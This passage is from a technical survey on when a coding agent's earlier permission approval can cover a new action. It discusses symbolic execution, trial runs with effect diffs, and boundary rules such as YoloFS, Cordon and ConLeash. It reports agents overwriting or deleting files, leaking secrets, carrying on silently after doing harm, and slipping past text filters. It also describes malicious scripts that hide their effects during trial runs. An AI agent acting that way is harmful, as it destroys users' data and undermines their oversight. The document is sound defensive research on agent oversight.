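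The proof still assumes that nothing else happens while a statement runs. If the agent splits the approved deletion into one statement for drafts from before 2025 and another for drafts from 2025, the two remove the same orders as the single statement, as long as nobody else is using the database. If the colleague imports old orders between the two, the second statement also deletes imported drafts that arrived too late for the single statement to delete. Running both in one transaction can prevent this if the database keeps out other people's changes until the transaction ends. A trial run inside a transaction can also show what the triggers and cascades changed in the database.

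## Third view, for programs: compare every path by symbolic execution

Proof can also work for ordinary programs and shell scripts, but a program may take many paths depending on what it finds. A proof that two programs agree has to cover all of them. *Symbolic execution* runs a program on unknown inputs and follows each path separately.

*Symbolic Execution and Program Testing* (King, 1976) presents the method as a practical compromise between testing a program on sample inputs and proving it correct. One of its examples is a program that adds three numbers. Running the program on 1, 3 and 5 returns 9 and tests only those inputs, while running it symbolically on a, b and c returns a + b + c, which covers every choice of three whole numbers.

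Most programs also contain conditions, and symbolic execution handles them like this:

1. Replace each unknown input with a symbol and calculate with formulas instead of values.
2. At each condition, check whether the assumptions made so far already settle it.
3. If they don't, split the run in two. One run assumes that the condition is true and the other that it is false.
4. Add the new assumption to that run's *path condition*, which lists everything assumed along the route.

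Each finished path gives a formula that states its path condition and result. Joining these formulas with "or" gives one formula for the whole program. *ARDiff* (Badihi, Akinotcho and colleagues, 2020) describes how to compare two programs with formulas M and M′. A solver searches for values that make ¬(M ⇔ M′) true, which would be an input on which the programs differ. If no such values exist, the programs are equivalent. The solver can also return "unknown".

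### Two scripts that clear a folder

Suppose the developer has approved script A, which removes `build` if it is a folder and then creates it again:

`if [ -d build ]; then rm -rf build; fi; mkdir build`

The agent now proposes script B, which leaves out the check:

`rm -rf build; mkdir build`

Let k stand for what is called `build` at the start. Assume that it is a folder, an ordinary file or absent, and that the agent has permission to delete and create it. Script A splits at the `if`. When k is a folder, the script deletes it and creates an empty one. Otherwise it goes straight to `mkdir`, which works only if nothing has that name yet, so the run splits again. If r is what is called `build` at the end, script A has three paths:

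- k = folder and r = empty folder
- k = absent and r = empty folder
- k = file and r = the original file, because `mkdir` fails

Script B has only one path. `rm -rf` deletes whatever is there and gives no error if there is nothing, so r is always an empty folder.

The software uses the solver to search for a value of k that gives the two scripts different results, and the solver returns k = file. If someone has saved notes in a file called `build`, script A leaves the notes intact, but script B destroys them.

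The scripts aren't equivalent, but the approval may still be reusable. If the software rules out k = file and reruns the solver, the solver finds no difference. The approval of A can then cover a run of B whenever `build` isn't an ordinary file, provided the approval still covers clearing the folder's current contents. The software can check this just before the run, as long as nothing can replace `build` between the check and the run.

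### Comparing two versions of the same program

Agents often edit a script and run it again. Comparing what the two versions do could avoid some of the prompts that a stored digest causes, such as the prompt after an edit that only renames a variable.

*Differential symbolic execution*, Person's 2009 dissertation, uses the fact that two versions of a program usually share most of their code. The method treats each unchanged block as a black box that always returns the same output for the same input, so the solver doesn't have to analyze the code inside. The method reports the inputs on which the versions differ and what each version does with them.

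A NASA poster, *Differential Symbolic Execution*, shows such a report for the function `match`, which takes two objects. If either object is missing, the old version crashes. The new version returns "true" if both are missing and "false" if only one is. A permission prompt could include a report like this.

Treating unchanged code as a black box can hide information needed to show that two versions are equivalent. In an example from Badihi and colleagues, both versions set `acc` to 200. One later divides by `200 + bess` and the other by `acc + bess`, which are equal. Because the line that sets `acc` is unchanged, the method hides it. The solver can then assign `acc` another value and report a difference that never occurs, which would cause an unnecessary approval prompt.

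*Regression verification* means proving that a new version of a program keeps the old one's behaviour. One method, IMP-S, finds every statement that an edit could affect and drops the parts of the formulas that contain none of those statements. The remaining formulas can still contain complicated calculations that don't affect the comparison, and the solver then often returns "unknown". Badihi and colleagues' tool, ARDiff, first hides all the unchanged code and then restores the pieces that seem to matter.

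They tested the three methods on numerical functions, some of them from an aviation safety program, after making realistic edits to each:

| Method | Equivalent pairs proved, out of 73 | Differing pairs detected, out of 69 |
|---|---|---|
| Differential symbolic execution | 35 | 27 |
| IMP-S | 51 | 36 |
| ARDiff | 63 | 38 |

A matching rule built on ARDiff would have prompted needlessly for 10 of the 73 equivalent pairs. The comparison also assumes that the functions always finish and have no side effects. The side effects of an agent's scripts are what the developer cares about, so a checker would have to treat every file change and message sent as an output.

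When a pair remains undecided, most tools report only "unknown". *PASDA* (Glock, Pichler and Pinzger, 2023) splits the comparison into parts and gives a best-effort classification where it can't find a proof. A result of "probably equivalent" isn't enough to justify reusing an approval, but the software could include it in the prompt.

### Comparing independent implementations

In *Practical, low-effort equivalence verification of real code*, Ramos and Engler compare functions that different people wrote for the same job. Their tool, UC-KLEE, gives two C functions the same unknown inputs and follows the paths through both. At the end of each path, a solver checks whether the functions could return different values or leave different contents in the memory reachable from their inputs and results. If both functions crash with the same error, UC-KLEE counts that as agreement.

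Ramos and Engler ran UC-KLEE on 143 functions that appear in both Newlib and uClibc, two implementations of C's standard library. UC-KLEE verified 66 as equivalent and found differences in 57. The other 20 ran out of time or used code that the tool couldn't handle. The 66 equivalence results hold only for a single call with inputs up to a fixed size.

One of the differences resembles the example of the two scripts. The function `remove` is supposed to delete both files and folders. uClibc's version does, but Newlib's returns an error when given a folder. UC-KLEE found this because the unknown file name could refer to a file or a folder.

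Some differences between functions don't matter. The C standard lets `isdigit`, which tests whether a character is a digit, return any nonzero number for "yes". Ramos and Engler therefore added a short filter that turns every nonzero result into 1. The designer of a matching rule would need similar filters for effects that don't matter, such as timestamps.

Ramos and Engler also compared 622 functions with identical copies of themselves. UC-KLEE verified only 335 of them and falsely reported differences in 12. A matching rule could avoid this by comparing the texts first, but the results show that the method fails on much ordinary code and that the checker itself can have bugs.

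### Alive2 and refinement

A compiler turns source code into a form that a computer can run, and often rewrites the code to make it faster. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) checks the rewrites made by LLVM, a widely used compiler, by comparing a function before and after the change.

Alive2 tests for *refinement*, which means that for every input, the new function may do only what the old one could have done. In *Alive2 Part 1*, Lopes and Regehr explain that they don't require equivalence because compilers often change what code means in ways the rules allow. For instance, if the old function could return either 0 or 1, the new one may always return 0.

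Refinement resembles coverage, but the two can give different answers. Deleting 3 of the 40 approved orders isn't a refinement, because the approved statement would never have deleted only three, but it is covered if the approval sets an upper limit. Refinement can also allow too much. In LLVM, some errors, such as dividing by zero, count as *undefined behaviour*, and if the original function makes such an error, the new one may do anything. That freedom helps a compiler produce faster code, but an approval shouldn't allow every action just because the approved script contains a bug.

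Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own test suite and reported 47 new bugs. They also compiled SQLite, a database program, and compared about 12,200 pairs of functions that the compiler had changed. Alive2 validated 2,314 pairs, or 19%, and found 38 violations. It ran out of time on another 2,102 pairs, and 7,543 used features it didn't support.

Alive2 follows each loop for a fixed number of rounds, so its validation holds only up to that limit. When Lopes and colleagues tested it on 36 known bugs, it missed 7, including one that appeared only after about 65,000 rounds of a loop.

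They accepted such misses to avoid false alarms, which is sensible for compiler developers, who would soon ignore a tool that kept reporting nonexistent bugs. When reusing approvals, false alarms are better than misses, so the software should ask the developer whenever the limit cuts a loop short.

### Loops, too many paths and missing models

Loops are difficult because each extra round can create another path. King's example program, which raises x to the power y by repeated multiplication, has one path for y below 1, another for y = 1, another for y = 2, and so on without end. Badihi and colleagues mention two or five rounds as typical limits. If a script copies files in a loop and deletes `customers.csv` after the sixth round, a check that stops after five would miss the deletion.

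A proof can get around the limit with a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the first round and stays true after each one. For a script that clears the build folder file by file, the invariant might be "nothing outside `build` has changed". If the solver can show that any one round preserves the invariant, then the invariant holds after any number of rounds. But a person or another program has to find a suitable invariant first.

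Even without loops, a program with 30 independent conditions in a row has 2³⁰ paths, more than a billion. The solver can also fail on a single path if the arithmetic is complicated, particularly when the path multiplies unknown numbers together.

For agents, missing models are probably the worst problem. A checker can't follow a call into a program or service unless it has the code or a description of what the call does. Alive2 lacked definitions for some functions that handle text, files and other input and output. Nearly every line of a shell script calls another program. In the example with `build`, the comparison depended on knowing that `mkdir` fails if a file with that name already exists.

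### Shell and configuration scripts

A checker for shell scripts needs an exact definition of the shell's behavior. *Executable Formal Semantics for the POSIX Shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2020) gives one for the POSIX standard, which Bash and similar shells aim to follow. This mathematical definition, called Smoosh, can also run scripts. In three test suites, it followed the standard more closely than any of the seven other shells tested.

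Smoosh can run with real system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system. It can also run symbolically with a model of the operating system and show each step the shell takes to expand and carry out a line. This would help a checker read quotation marks, variables and redirections correctly. Smoosh doesn't describe what a separate program such as `rm` does once the shell starts it.

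The CoLiS project analysed the scripts that install, update and remove software on Debian, a version of Linux. *Analysing installation scenarios of Debian packages* counts 28,814 of these scripts, which run with full control over the computer. The project translates them into a simpler language with an exact meaning, describes the effects of common commands as constraints on the tree of folders, and uses symbolic execution to look for violations of Debian's rules, which has revealed bugs in recent packages. But Treinen, in *Towards the Formal Verification of Maintainer Scripts*, calls automatic verification of all the scripts impossible, partly because they can do such varied things.

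CoLiS checks each script against a policy rather than against another script, which may suit approvals better. If the developer has approved changes only inside `build`, the software can try to prove that the new script stays within that limit, even if it does something quite different from the approved script.

Rehearsal, a tool that Rian Shambaugh, Aaron Weiss and Arjun Guha published in 2016, checks configurations for Puppet. A Puppet configuration lists the files, programs and user accounts that a computer should have, but it doesn't always fully specify the order in which Puppet sets them up. Rehearsal uses a solver to check whether every permitted order leads to the same state. It can then check whether the configuration is idempotent, meaning that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. Both checks compare a program with a variant of itself.

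Shseer looks for bugs in shell scripts, such as accidentally deleting a system folder. It executes a script symbolically and tracks what the script has done to the files. For each command, it needs a *precondition*, which states what must be true beforehand, and a *postcondition*, which states what will be true afterwards. People used to write these by hand, which takes a long time because a command can behave differently with each combination of options and in each version.

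### Learning what each command does

Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues (2025), in *Caruca*, automate this work by running each command many times and recording what happens:

1. A language model reads the command's manual and lists its options and the types of argument it accepts.
2. Caruca generates calls with up to four options. It pairs them with different starting states, in which a path may be missing or lead to a file, an empty folder or a folder with something in it.
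3. It runs each call in a sandbox and records the system calls and the changes to files.
4. It turns these records into preconditions and postconditions.

For `rm`, Caruca generates about 8.7 million combinations of call and starting state. It finds that plain `rm` deletes a file but fails on a folder, and that after `rm -rf` the path is gone and the command reports success, whether the path led to a file, a folder or nothing. Comparing scripts A and B requires this information.

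Lamprou and colleagues compared Caruca's specifications for 60 commands with handwritten ones, and 59 of Caruca's were correct. The exception was git, which needs a folder that already contains a project's history. With Caruca's specifications, Shseer found the bugs in all 12 of its test scripts. The language model's list of options and arguments was completely right for 116 of 120 commands.

Lamprou and colleagues also collected 666,468 calls from scripts on GitHub to see how many Caruca had covered. They report 97.78%, but only about 10% of the calls exactly matched one that Caruca had run. Treating any two paths of the same kind as interchangeable, and any two whole numbers, raises the share to 18%. Treating all other text as interchangeable too raises it to 94%.

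The last step is a large one, and Lamprou and colleagues point out that it isn't valid for commands such as `xargs`, which can run whatever command its arguments contain. When they applied the step only to commands that mostly print or filter text, the share was about 35%. So the high coverage depends on the kind of normalisation that makes text matching risky.

Caruca doesn't vary environment variables, so it would miss a setting that makes a command use a different database. Its model of files also leaves out symbolic links, so a comparison that used only this model would miss the case where `build` is a link to an ordinary file, and script B deletes the link but script A doesn't. Caruca also records mainly file activity, so a command that uploads the customer list could look like one that only reads it. Lamprou and colleagues say the tracing can include other system calls, but somebody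 would have to choose them and write rules for interpreting them.

For `npm test`, the checker would also have to analyse the project's own code, including any libraries it uses.

The published tests of these tools cover compilers, libraries, installation scripts and bug-finding, not approval reuse. So they don't show how many prompts such a tool would save an agent's user, or how often it would wrongly reuse an approval.

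### Asking a language model whether two programs agree

A language model can give an answer about almost any pair of programs, including those a solver can't handle. *EquiBench* (2025) tests this ability with 2,400 pairs, some equivalent and some not. The task is harder than predicting the output of a single run, because the model has to consider every possible input.

Models have improved so much since early 2025 that scores from that time would be a poor guide to current ones. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, of which 900 are equivalent to an approved one and 100 are not. Even a model that classifies 95% of each group correctly would cause 45 needless prompts and treat 5 of the differing commands as equivalent. The result could be much worse if an attacker influences the commands and looks for pairs that the model gets wrong.

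A safer approach is to have another program check the model's suggestions, as SeQLean does for database queries. If the model predicts that scripts A and B differ, it can suggest trying them with an ordinary file called `build`, and the software can run both on copies to check. If it predicts that two scripts are equivalent, it can propose a proof or a missing loop invariant for a solver to check. A wrong suggestion then wastes some time but can't cause an approval to be reused, as long as the solver is correct and has accurate descriptions of the commands.

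## Fourth view: run the action first and compare its effects

Text rules and proofs are both ways to work out what an action will do before running it. Under the fourth view, the software runs the action somewhere it can still discard the result, checks what changed, and then decides whether an earlier approval applies.

The case for this view is that people care about what happens to their files, orders and customers, and the software can record what happens before making it permanent. A trial run measures an action's consequence, which the other views have to predict. This works even for `extra.sh`, which may or may not go on to delete `customers.csv`. The software runs the script on a copy and stops it after a minute. If the customer list is gone from the copy, the software discards the copy. If the script hasn't got that far, the software can keep the result.

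*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a command's text gives no sign of its harmful effects. An agent runs `cargo build`, the usual command for compiling a Rust project, and a permission prompt would show only that ordinary command. But one of the project's dependencies is malicious, and its build script reads the developer's private login key and edits the shell's settings.

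### From snapshot to commit

The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a snapshot, so that the software can return to the present state.
2. Run the action in isolation, with a time limit.
3. Compare the result with the snapshot and write down the differences. This list is the effect diff.
4. Decide whether the approval covers everything on the list, and prompt the developer if it doesn't.
5. Commit the result, which makes it permanent, or roll back to the snapshot.

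A snapshot of files doesn't need a full copy. Linux's OverlayFS keeps the original files read-only and puts a writable layer on top. When a program changes a file, OverlayFS first copies it into the top layer (*copy-on-write*), and when a program deletes one, OverlayFS leaves a marker that hides the original. The top layer then holds roughly the effect diff, and discarding it undoes the action.

For databases, a transaction does the same job:

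`BEGIN; DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'draft' RETURNING id; ROLLBACK;`

PostgreSQL deletes the drafts, lists their order numbers and then rolls back the deletion. The developer needs the list because a count of 40 doesn't show whether these are the 40 orders they had in mind. A rollback doesn't reset PostgreSQL's automatic counters, though, so a trial run that creates invoices can leave gaps in the numbering.

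Some services offer a *dry run*, which processes a request without carrying it out. In Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, the server checks the request, fills in defaults, makes any automatic edits and returns the object it would have stored. A dry run requires the same permissions as the real request, so the supervising software can't do one with a read-only account.

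Terraform, a tool for setting up servers and other cloud services, predicts its effects instead. It compares a description of what should exist with its record of what does exist, and produces a *plan* that lists what it will create, change and delete. The developer can save the plan to a file, inspect it and apply it later, and so approves a list of effects rather than a command. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, Terraform then carries out the saved operations, including deletions, without a prompt, because it treats passing the plan file as the approval.

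### YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, for running agents this way. They first studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Overwriting and other harmful writes made up 44% of those cases, deletion 39% and leaked secrets 17%. In 42%, the harm extended outside the project folder, so a snapshot of the project alone would not have captured it.

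In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 40% of those that covered recovery, the loss was at least partly permanent. In 52 of the 290 reports, a filter that checked a command's text failed to catch its effect, for instance because it blocked `rm` but not Python's `os.remove`. People are probably more likely to post about serious losses, so these figures are weak evidence of how often agents cause harm.

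YoloFS sits between the agent's commands and the real files, and the commands can't go around it. It works like this:

- When a command changes a file, YoloFS changes a copy in a separate store. When a command deletes or renames a file, YoloFS only notes that the path is now empty or leads somewhere else.
- It writes each change to a journal, along with what the path led to before.
- After each command, it puts a marker in the journal. The net changes between two markers are that command's effect diff, so a temporary file that the command creates and then deletes doesn't appear.
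- The agent sees the diff and can go back to any earlier marker. Only the user can commit the changes to the real files.

OverlayFS could provide some of this, but it copies a whole file to rename it. It also combines the changes from every command in one layer. Giving each command its own layer slows down file access, and in Zhong and colleagues' tests OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots. YoloFS read and wrote files at almost normal speed, and took an extra 3.5 seconds to commit over 100,000 files after work on the Linux kernel.

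Undoing a change doesn't help once an agent has read a secret. YoloFS therefore pauses a command that tries to read a protected file and asks the user.

To test the system, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 small projects in which a routine command does hidden damage, such as a code checker that deletes source files. Claude Code without YoloFS let the damage happen in 10 of them and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in 8 and accepted the changes in the other 3. In one of those 3, a script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original, and the agent took this for normal deployment.

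Zhong and colleagues count all 11 as protected, because the changes were still waiting for the user's review. That is true of the real files, but nobody reviewed the three diffs in the test. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot. Installing one package in a real project can add thousands of files.

An outside test in *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) was less favourable. It extended the projects to 102 dangerous tasks and used a different language model as the agent. With YoloFS, 35.3% of the tasks ended in harm. The agent went back to an earlier state in 66 runs, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm. The test seems to measure what the agent left in place, so a careful user might still have rejected some of those changes before the commit.

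On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS also reduced the number of prompts per task from 0.9 to 0.4.

### Comparing two effect diffs

These tests cover judging the effects of one action. To reuse an approval, the software must also store the diff that the developer approved and compare a later action's diff with it. Neither Zhong and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested this. When a YoloFS user chooses "don't ask again", the answer applies to a path, whatever a later command does there. So the rest of this view is a design that follows from the tested parts, and nobody seems to have measured how often two diffs would match in practice.

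The comparison has to allow some differences between the diffs, since each run happens at a different time. The Kubernetes documentation lists values that will probably differ between a dry run and the real request, including creation times, random names and identifiers, version numbers and automatically assigned network addresses. The comparison could start by ignoring these.

The same list includes any field that an automatic editing step sets. An approval shouldn't ignore all of those, because such a step could change which account a program runs under. The software should keep at least:

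- the path of each file, or the identity of each database row
- the kind of change, and the contents before and after
- the recipient and content of anything the action sends
- permissions, meaning who can read, change or run something

Suppose the agent runs `find build -type f -delete`, and the developer approves the resulting diff. The agent then changes some code, rebuilds the project and runs the command again:

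| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | `build/app.js` (version 1) | `build/app.js` (version 2) |
| Deleted | `build/style.css` | `build/style.css` |
| Deleted | `build/tmp-7f3a.log` | `build/tmp-c210.log` |
| Folder last changed | 10:04 | 10:31 |

The software ignores the times. It can treat the two log files as the same if it accounts for the random ending that the build tool adds to their names. The difference in `app.js` is harder to handle. The most important thing about a deletion is usually what it destroys, and the contents of this file are new, so a strict comparison would prompt the developer. The developer would find the prompt pointless, because the build tool can make the file again.

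The software could find that out from the build's diff, which lists every file the build created, with a fingerprint of its contents. If each file in the second deletion still has the fingerprint it had when the build created it, another build can replace everything the deletion removes, and the software can reuse the approval. If a colleague has saved `notes.txt` in the folder, the software prompts the developer, because no build created that file. A text rule would treat both cases the same because the command is the same.

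If the agent runs the command twice without rebuilding in between, the second diff contains no deletions, and there is nothing to approve.

Commands that are worded differently can also produce the same diff. `rm build/*` would produce the same diff as the approved command if the folder has no subfolders or hidden files. The diff for `rm -rf build` would show one more deletion, the folder itself.

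It's less clear what to do if the second run deletes only `style.css`. This smaller diff is harmless, and the software should accept it. But fewer effects aren't always safer, as with the deletion that left out its backup. Similarly, moving a file creates it in one place and deletes it in another, so a run that does only the deletion can lose the file. YoloFS avoids this mistake by recording a move as a single entry. A cautious rule would accept a subset for deletions of replaceable files and require a full match for everything else.

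### Effects that leave the machine

Once `send_invoice(order=1042)` has reached the billing service, restoring the shop's files doesn't recall the invoice. Agents that run for months take many actions like this, and *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on them, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back. A later action, such as a refund, can sometimes compensate, but as Zhou and Zhang point out, a refund can't reverse a disclosure.

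The software can hold outgoing actions until it has decided whether to send them. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts local changes in a temporary copy, and messages and requests in an *outbox*. Each outbox entry records the recipient, the content and the earlier results it came from. Cordon checks everything the task has done so far, then either commits the local changes and sends what is in the outbox, or discards both.

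Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks that could lead an agent to break a rule. In some, the agent passed on a secret it had read earlier, while in others a clean-up command deleted too many files at once. An agent with no protection broke the rule in all 45. Versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. Chen and colleagues designed the tasks around the risks Cordon checks for, so it would probably do worse on others. Like YoloFS, Cordon evaluates the current work without comparing it with an earlier approved diff.

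Some outside effects don't have to wait. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) delays the effects that can wait, lets reversible ones happen and compensates for them if the task fails, and releases irreversible ones only at the commit. This relies on someone having classified each effect correctly. If the developer controls the remote system, a snapshot can include it. *Planarian* (2026) describes a rollback that undoes both a new local file and a database update.

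An outbox doesn't work if the agent needs the service's response before it can continue. For example, if the billing service assigns the invoice number and the agent has to quote it in an email, the agent can't write the email until the invoice has gone out. An outbox also holds only the request, not what the service will do with it. For outside effects, comparing diffs is therefore close to the first view, in which the software compares the exact requests.

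### When the next run turns out differently

A script might delete old files only on the first of the month, or pick an order at random to use as a test. A developer learns little from a single trial run about what such a script will do next time.

This is a serious problem for anyone who approves a command after one trial and then lets it run freely. It matters much less if the software makes a new diff every time, because approval then doesn't depend on the next run being like the last one. On the first of the month, the diff contains the extra deletions and the software prompts the developer.

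Within one run, the trial can differ from the real execution if the software executes the action twice, first to inspect its effects and then for real. A malicious script could also detect the trial and do nothing harmful until it ends. The simplest remedy is to execute the action once and keep that result. Wu and colleagues' system, CAPER, does this with the network switched off.

A trial run can still miss delayed effects. A command might install a script that git will run at the next commit, or schedule a job for midnight. The diff shows the new script or job but not what it will do. The software should treat such changes as new effects that need their own approval, and run later commands under observation too.

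A dry run gives the software no result to keep, so the software depends on the service to simulate the action accurately. Kubernetes' *KEP-576*, the design proposal for dry runs, notes that the plug-ins which check and edit requests may have side effects, so the plug-ins' developers had to add support for dry runs. If a request would trigger a plug-in whose side effects aren't safe in a dry run, Kubernetes rejects the dry run. That's the right choice for approvals too, because the software can then ask the developer instead of relying on an incomplete diff.

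### When the state moves on before the commit

Suppose the agent's trial run updates the price list, and a colleague corrects a price in the real file before the software commits the trial's changes. Copying the trial version over the real one would erase the correction, and the diff would not have shown this loss.

Terraform guards against this with two values in its record of what exists. The contributor apparentlymart describes them in kansberry's forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*. The *lineage* identifies a series of records, and the *serial* is a number that goes up with each new record. A saved plan contains both values, and Terraform applies the plan only if they match those in the latest record.

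This check is both too strict and too loose. If a colleague uses Terraform to add an unrelated server, the serial goes up and the developer has to make a new plan. But if the colleague changes something directly on the cloud provider's website, Terraform's record stays the same and the check still passes. HashiCorp's *Provisioning Infrastructure with Terraform*, written for an older version, describes it as an advantage that a saved plan makes exactly the approved changes even if the real infrastructure has changed. That can be dangerous for approvals, because the plan might delete a test database that now holds real customers' data.

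A narrower check can cover only the files that the trial run read or changed. The software records a fingerprint of each one and compares it with the real file's fingerprint at commit time. The check includes files that the action only read, because a sales report is out of date if the orders have changed since the trial. If any fingerprint differs, the software discards the result and runs the action again. Kubernetes makes a similar check for a single object by comparing version numbers, much as HTTP does with the `If-Match` header.

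In a database, the software can compare the diffs inside the open transaction and commit that same transaction if they match. If they don't, it should roll back before prompting the developer, so that nobody waits for locked rows. Once the developer approves, it can run the statement again and check the order numbers as before.

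## Fifth view: an approval covers whatever stays inside a granted boundary

Suppose the developer lets the agent read the shop's source folder. Reading `cart.py` and reading `tax.py` aren't equivalent, because they disclose different code. But the developer has already allowed access to the whole folder and has no reason to answer a prompt for each file. Supporters of this view conclude that equivalence is the wrong test. They treat an approval as an upper limit on what the agent may do, so the software only has to check that a new action stays within it.

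The earlier views mostly compare a new action with an approved one and take a match as a sign that the approval covers it. In this view, the developer states the limit, which is A in the definition of coverage, and the software checks C(b, t) ⊆ A directly. An action the agent has never tried can run without a prompt if it passes this check. A prefix rule such as `npm test *` is a kind of boundary too, though it limits a command's words instead of its effects.

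To compare boundaries, the software needs an order among them. Write x ⊑ y for "x lies inside y". This relation is a *partial order* if it meets three conditions:

- every boundary lies inside itself
- two boundaries that lie inside each other are the same
- if x lies inside y and y lies inside z, then x lies inside z

The order is "partial" because it leaves some pairs unranked. Neither reading the source folder nor writing to the invoices folder falls inside the other, so approving one doesn't cover the other.

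### ConLeash

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, present ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and its MCP tools. It describes each tool call with four labels:

- the source, where the data comes from
- the destination, where the data goes
- the sensitivity of the data, which is either "tainted" (sensitive) or "untainted"
- the effects, such as reading, writing, deleting or running code

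For sources and destinations, `exact` means one particular file, `parent` means its folder, and `local` means any file on the computer. `ctxt` is the text the agent's model is working with, `intnet` is the internal network, and `extnet` is the public internet. The order is `exact` ⊑ `parent` ⊑ `local` and `intnet` ⊑ `extnet`, and `ctxt` is not ordered relative to any of the others.

A call lies inside a rule only if all four of its labels do. The call's source and destination must lie inside the rule's source and destination, and the rule must permit the call's sensitivity and effects.

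Suppose the developer chooses "always allow" when the agent reads `main.py`, and again when it reads `utils.py`. ConLeash can merge the two resulting rules into one for the folder. The agent then tries to read `.env`, a file in the same folder that holds the billing service's password and that the developer has marked as sensitive:

| | Source | Destination | Sensitivity | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
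| Rule for `main.py` | exact | ctxt | untainted | read |
| Rule for `utils.py` | exact | ctxt | untainted | read |
| Merged folder rule | parent | ctxt | untainted | read |
| New call: read `.env` | parent | ctxt | tainted | read |

The new call matches the folder rule on three labels but not on sensitivity, so ConLeash prompts the developer. Deleting `utils.py` would fail the effects comparison, and emailing it to a customer would fail the destination comparison. Reading `cart.py` would pass all four comparisons and run without a prompt.

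Several rules can also cover the same call. ConLeash then uses only the closest ones, meaning those that contain no other matching rule. Suppose the developer has refused deletions in the project folder and later allows the agent to read, write and delete anywhere on the computer. Both rules cover a deletion in the project folder, but the refusal falls within the broader permission, so it is the closer rule and ConLeash blocks the call.

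Sometimes neither rule matches the call more closely. One rule might allow reading and writing in the project folder, while another blocks reading anywhere on the computer. The first has a narrower source (one folder), and the second has narrower effects (only reading). Both rules cover reading a project file, but they conflict, so ConLeash prompts the user. It also prompts the user if no rule covers the call.

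In Claude Code, by contrast, a refusal always overrides a permission, however specific the permission is. ConLeash gives this priority only to *invariants*, which are fixed prohibitions that the developer writes in ordinary language and that no later approval can override.

The containment test seems less sensible for ordinary refusals than for permissions. If a developer refuses writing, the test doesn't apply that refusal to a call that both reads and writes, even though the call includes what the developer refused. The call still goes back to the developer, unless another rule allows it.

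### Widening a rule after an answer

ConLeash's prompt lets the developer allow more than the exact call, because the next call usually names a different file and a rule for one exact call would prevent few prompts. When the agent wants to read `/project/src/lib/utils.py`, the developer can allow that file, the files in `/project/src/lib`, or everything under `/project/src`. The developer can also widen one label without changing the other three.

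Li and colleagues describe the ideal result as the smallest set of rules that still gives the same answer to every past call. This would be dangerous if taken literally. If the developer has only approved two reads, a single rule that lets the agent read, change and delete every local file fits that history as well as the folder rule, and is just as short. ConLeash avoids this by offering a few small steps and letting the developer choose.

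ConLeash also tracks sensitive data from one call to the next. If the agent reads a sensitive file, compresses it and tries to email the archive, the archive counts as sensitive. An invariant against sending such data outside can then block the email, even if the developer has approved each kind of call separately. When a call runs arbitrary code, ConLeash always marks the output as sensitive because it can't trace which data the code used.

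### What the labels leave out

The label `exact` records that a call concerns one file, but not which one. Reading `main.py` and reading a private `diary.txt` get the same four labels unless somebody has marked the diary as sensitive. Emailing an invoice to Mia and emailing it to a stranger both have the destination `extnet`. If only the labels are compared, approving one action in either pair would also cover the other.

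Li and colleagues restore this information with *refined bounds*, which add a specific path or recipient, or a pattern, to the rule. The pattern then matters as much as the labels, since a rule for `*@client.example` covers everyone at Mia's company.

The order of the labels can also cause trouble. Since intnet ⊑ extnet, a rule that lets the agent send data to the public internet also covers the internal network, unless a refined bound prevents it. This makes sense if the only worry is a leak, but a database server on the internal network may accept commands that no public site would.

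Some information has no label, such as the number of items an action affects. Deleting 40 drafts and deleting 3,040 are both deletions from the same table. Li and colleagues also note that their rules can't express time limits, such as an approval that lasts until the end of the day.

A language model produces the labels. The comparison is ordinary logic and always gives the same answer for the same labels, but if the model labels an upload as a local write, the comparison will wrongly approve it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees depend on correct labels. The model relies partly on the tool's own description, and Li and colleagues exclude malicious tool suppliers from the threats they consider. Labelling took 4.69 seconds per call, compared with 8.2 milliseconds for the comparison, so a practical version would need to prepare or store labels in advance.

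### How ConLeash performed

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of 2 to 19 tool calls. A language model wrote the sequences from tool descriptions from 13 real MCP servers, and the researchers reviewed them. Every call stayed within the approved boundary in 203 sequences, at least one call crossed it in 640, and at least one call broke an invariant in 141. ConLeash permitted 98.3% of the benign calls and caught 99.4% of the escalations.

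These results are less impressive than they look, because the correct answers came from simulating ConLeash's own algorithm. A perfect score would mean only that the model had given every call the expected labels, and a person might still disagree with some of the decisions. In most of the 640 sequences, the simulated user granted a rule made only of labels. Such a rule permits a later email to a different outside recipient, so ConLeash would be marked correct for letting it through.

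The needless prompts came mainly from inconsistent labels, where the model rated a call more strictly than an earlier call to the same tool. The misses were all violations of invariants. Catching some of them required distinctions that ConLeash's rules can't make, such as which guests at a meeting come from outside the company.

The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies. Of the 1,435 tool calls in these sessions, 291 crossed a boundary, and ConLeash found 278 of them (95.5%). In one session, the agent had permission to work in one project and deleted a folder in another. An "always allow" for the whole tool would have let all 291 through. But the researchers again used ConLeash's own definition of a crossing, and they don't report how many of the other 1,144 calls triggered needless prompts.

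Sixteen people then compared ConLeash with a standard prompt offering "allow", "deny" and "always allow" for the whole tool. Each completed three recorded tasks with each version. They chose a standing permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and in 13.3% with the standard prompt. ConLeash reused earlier approvals for 41.9% of the calls. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

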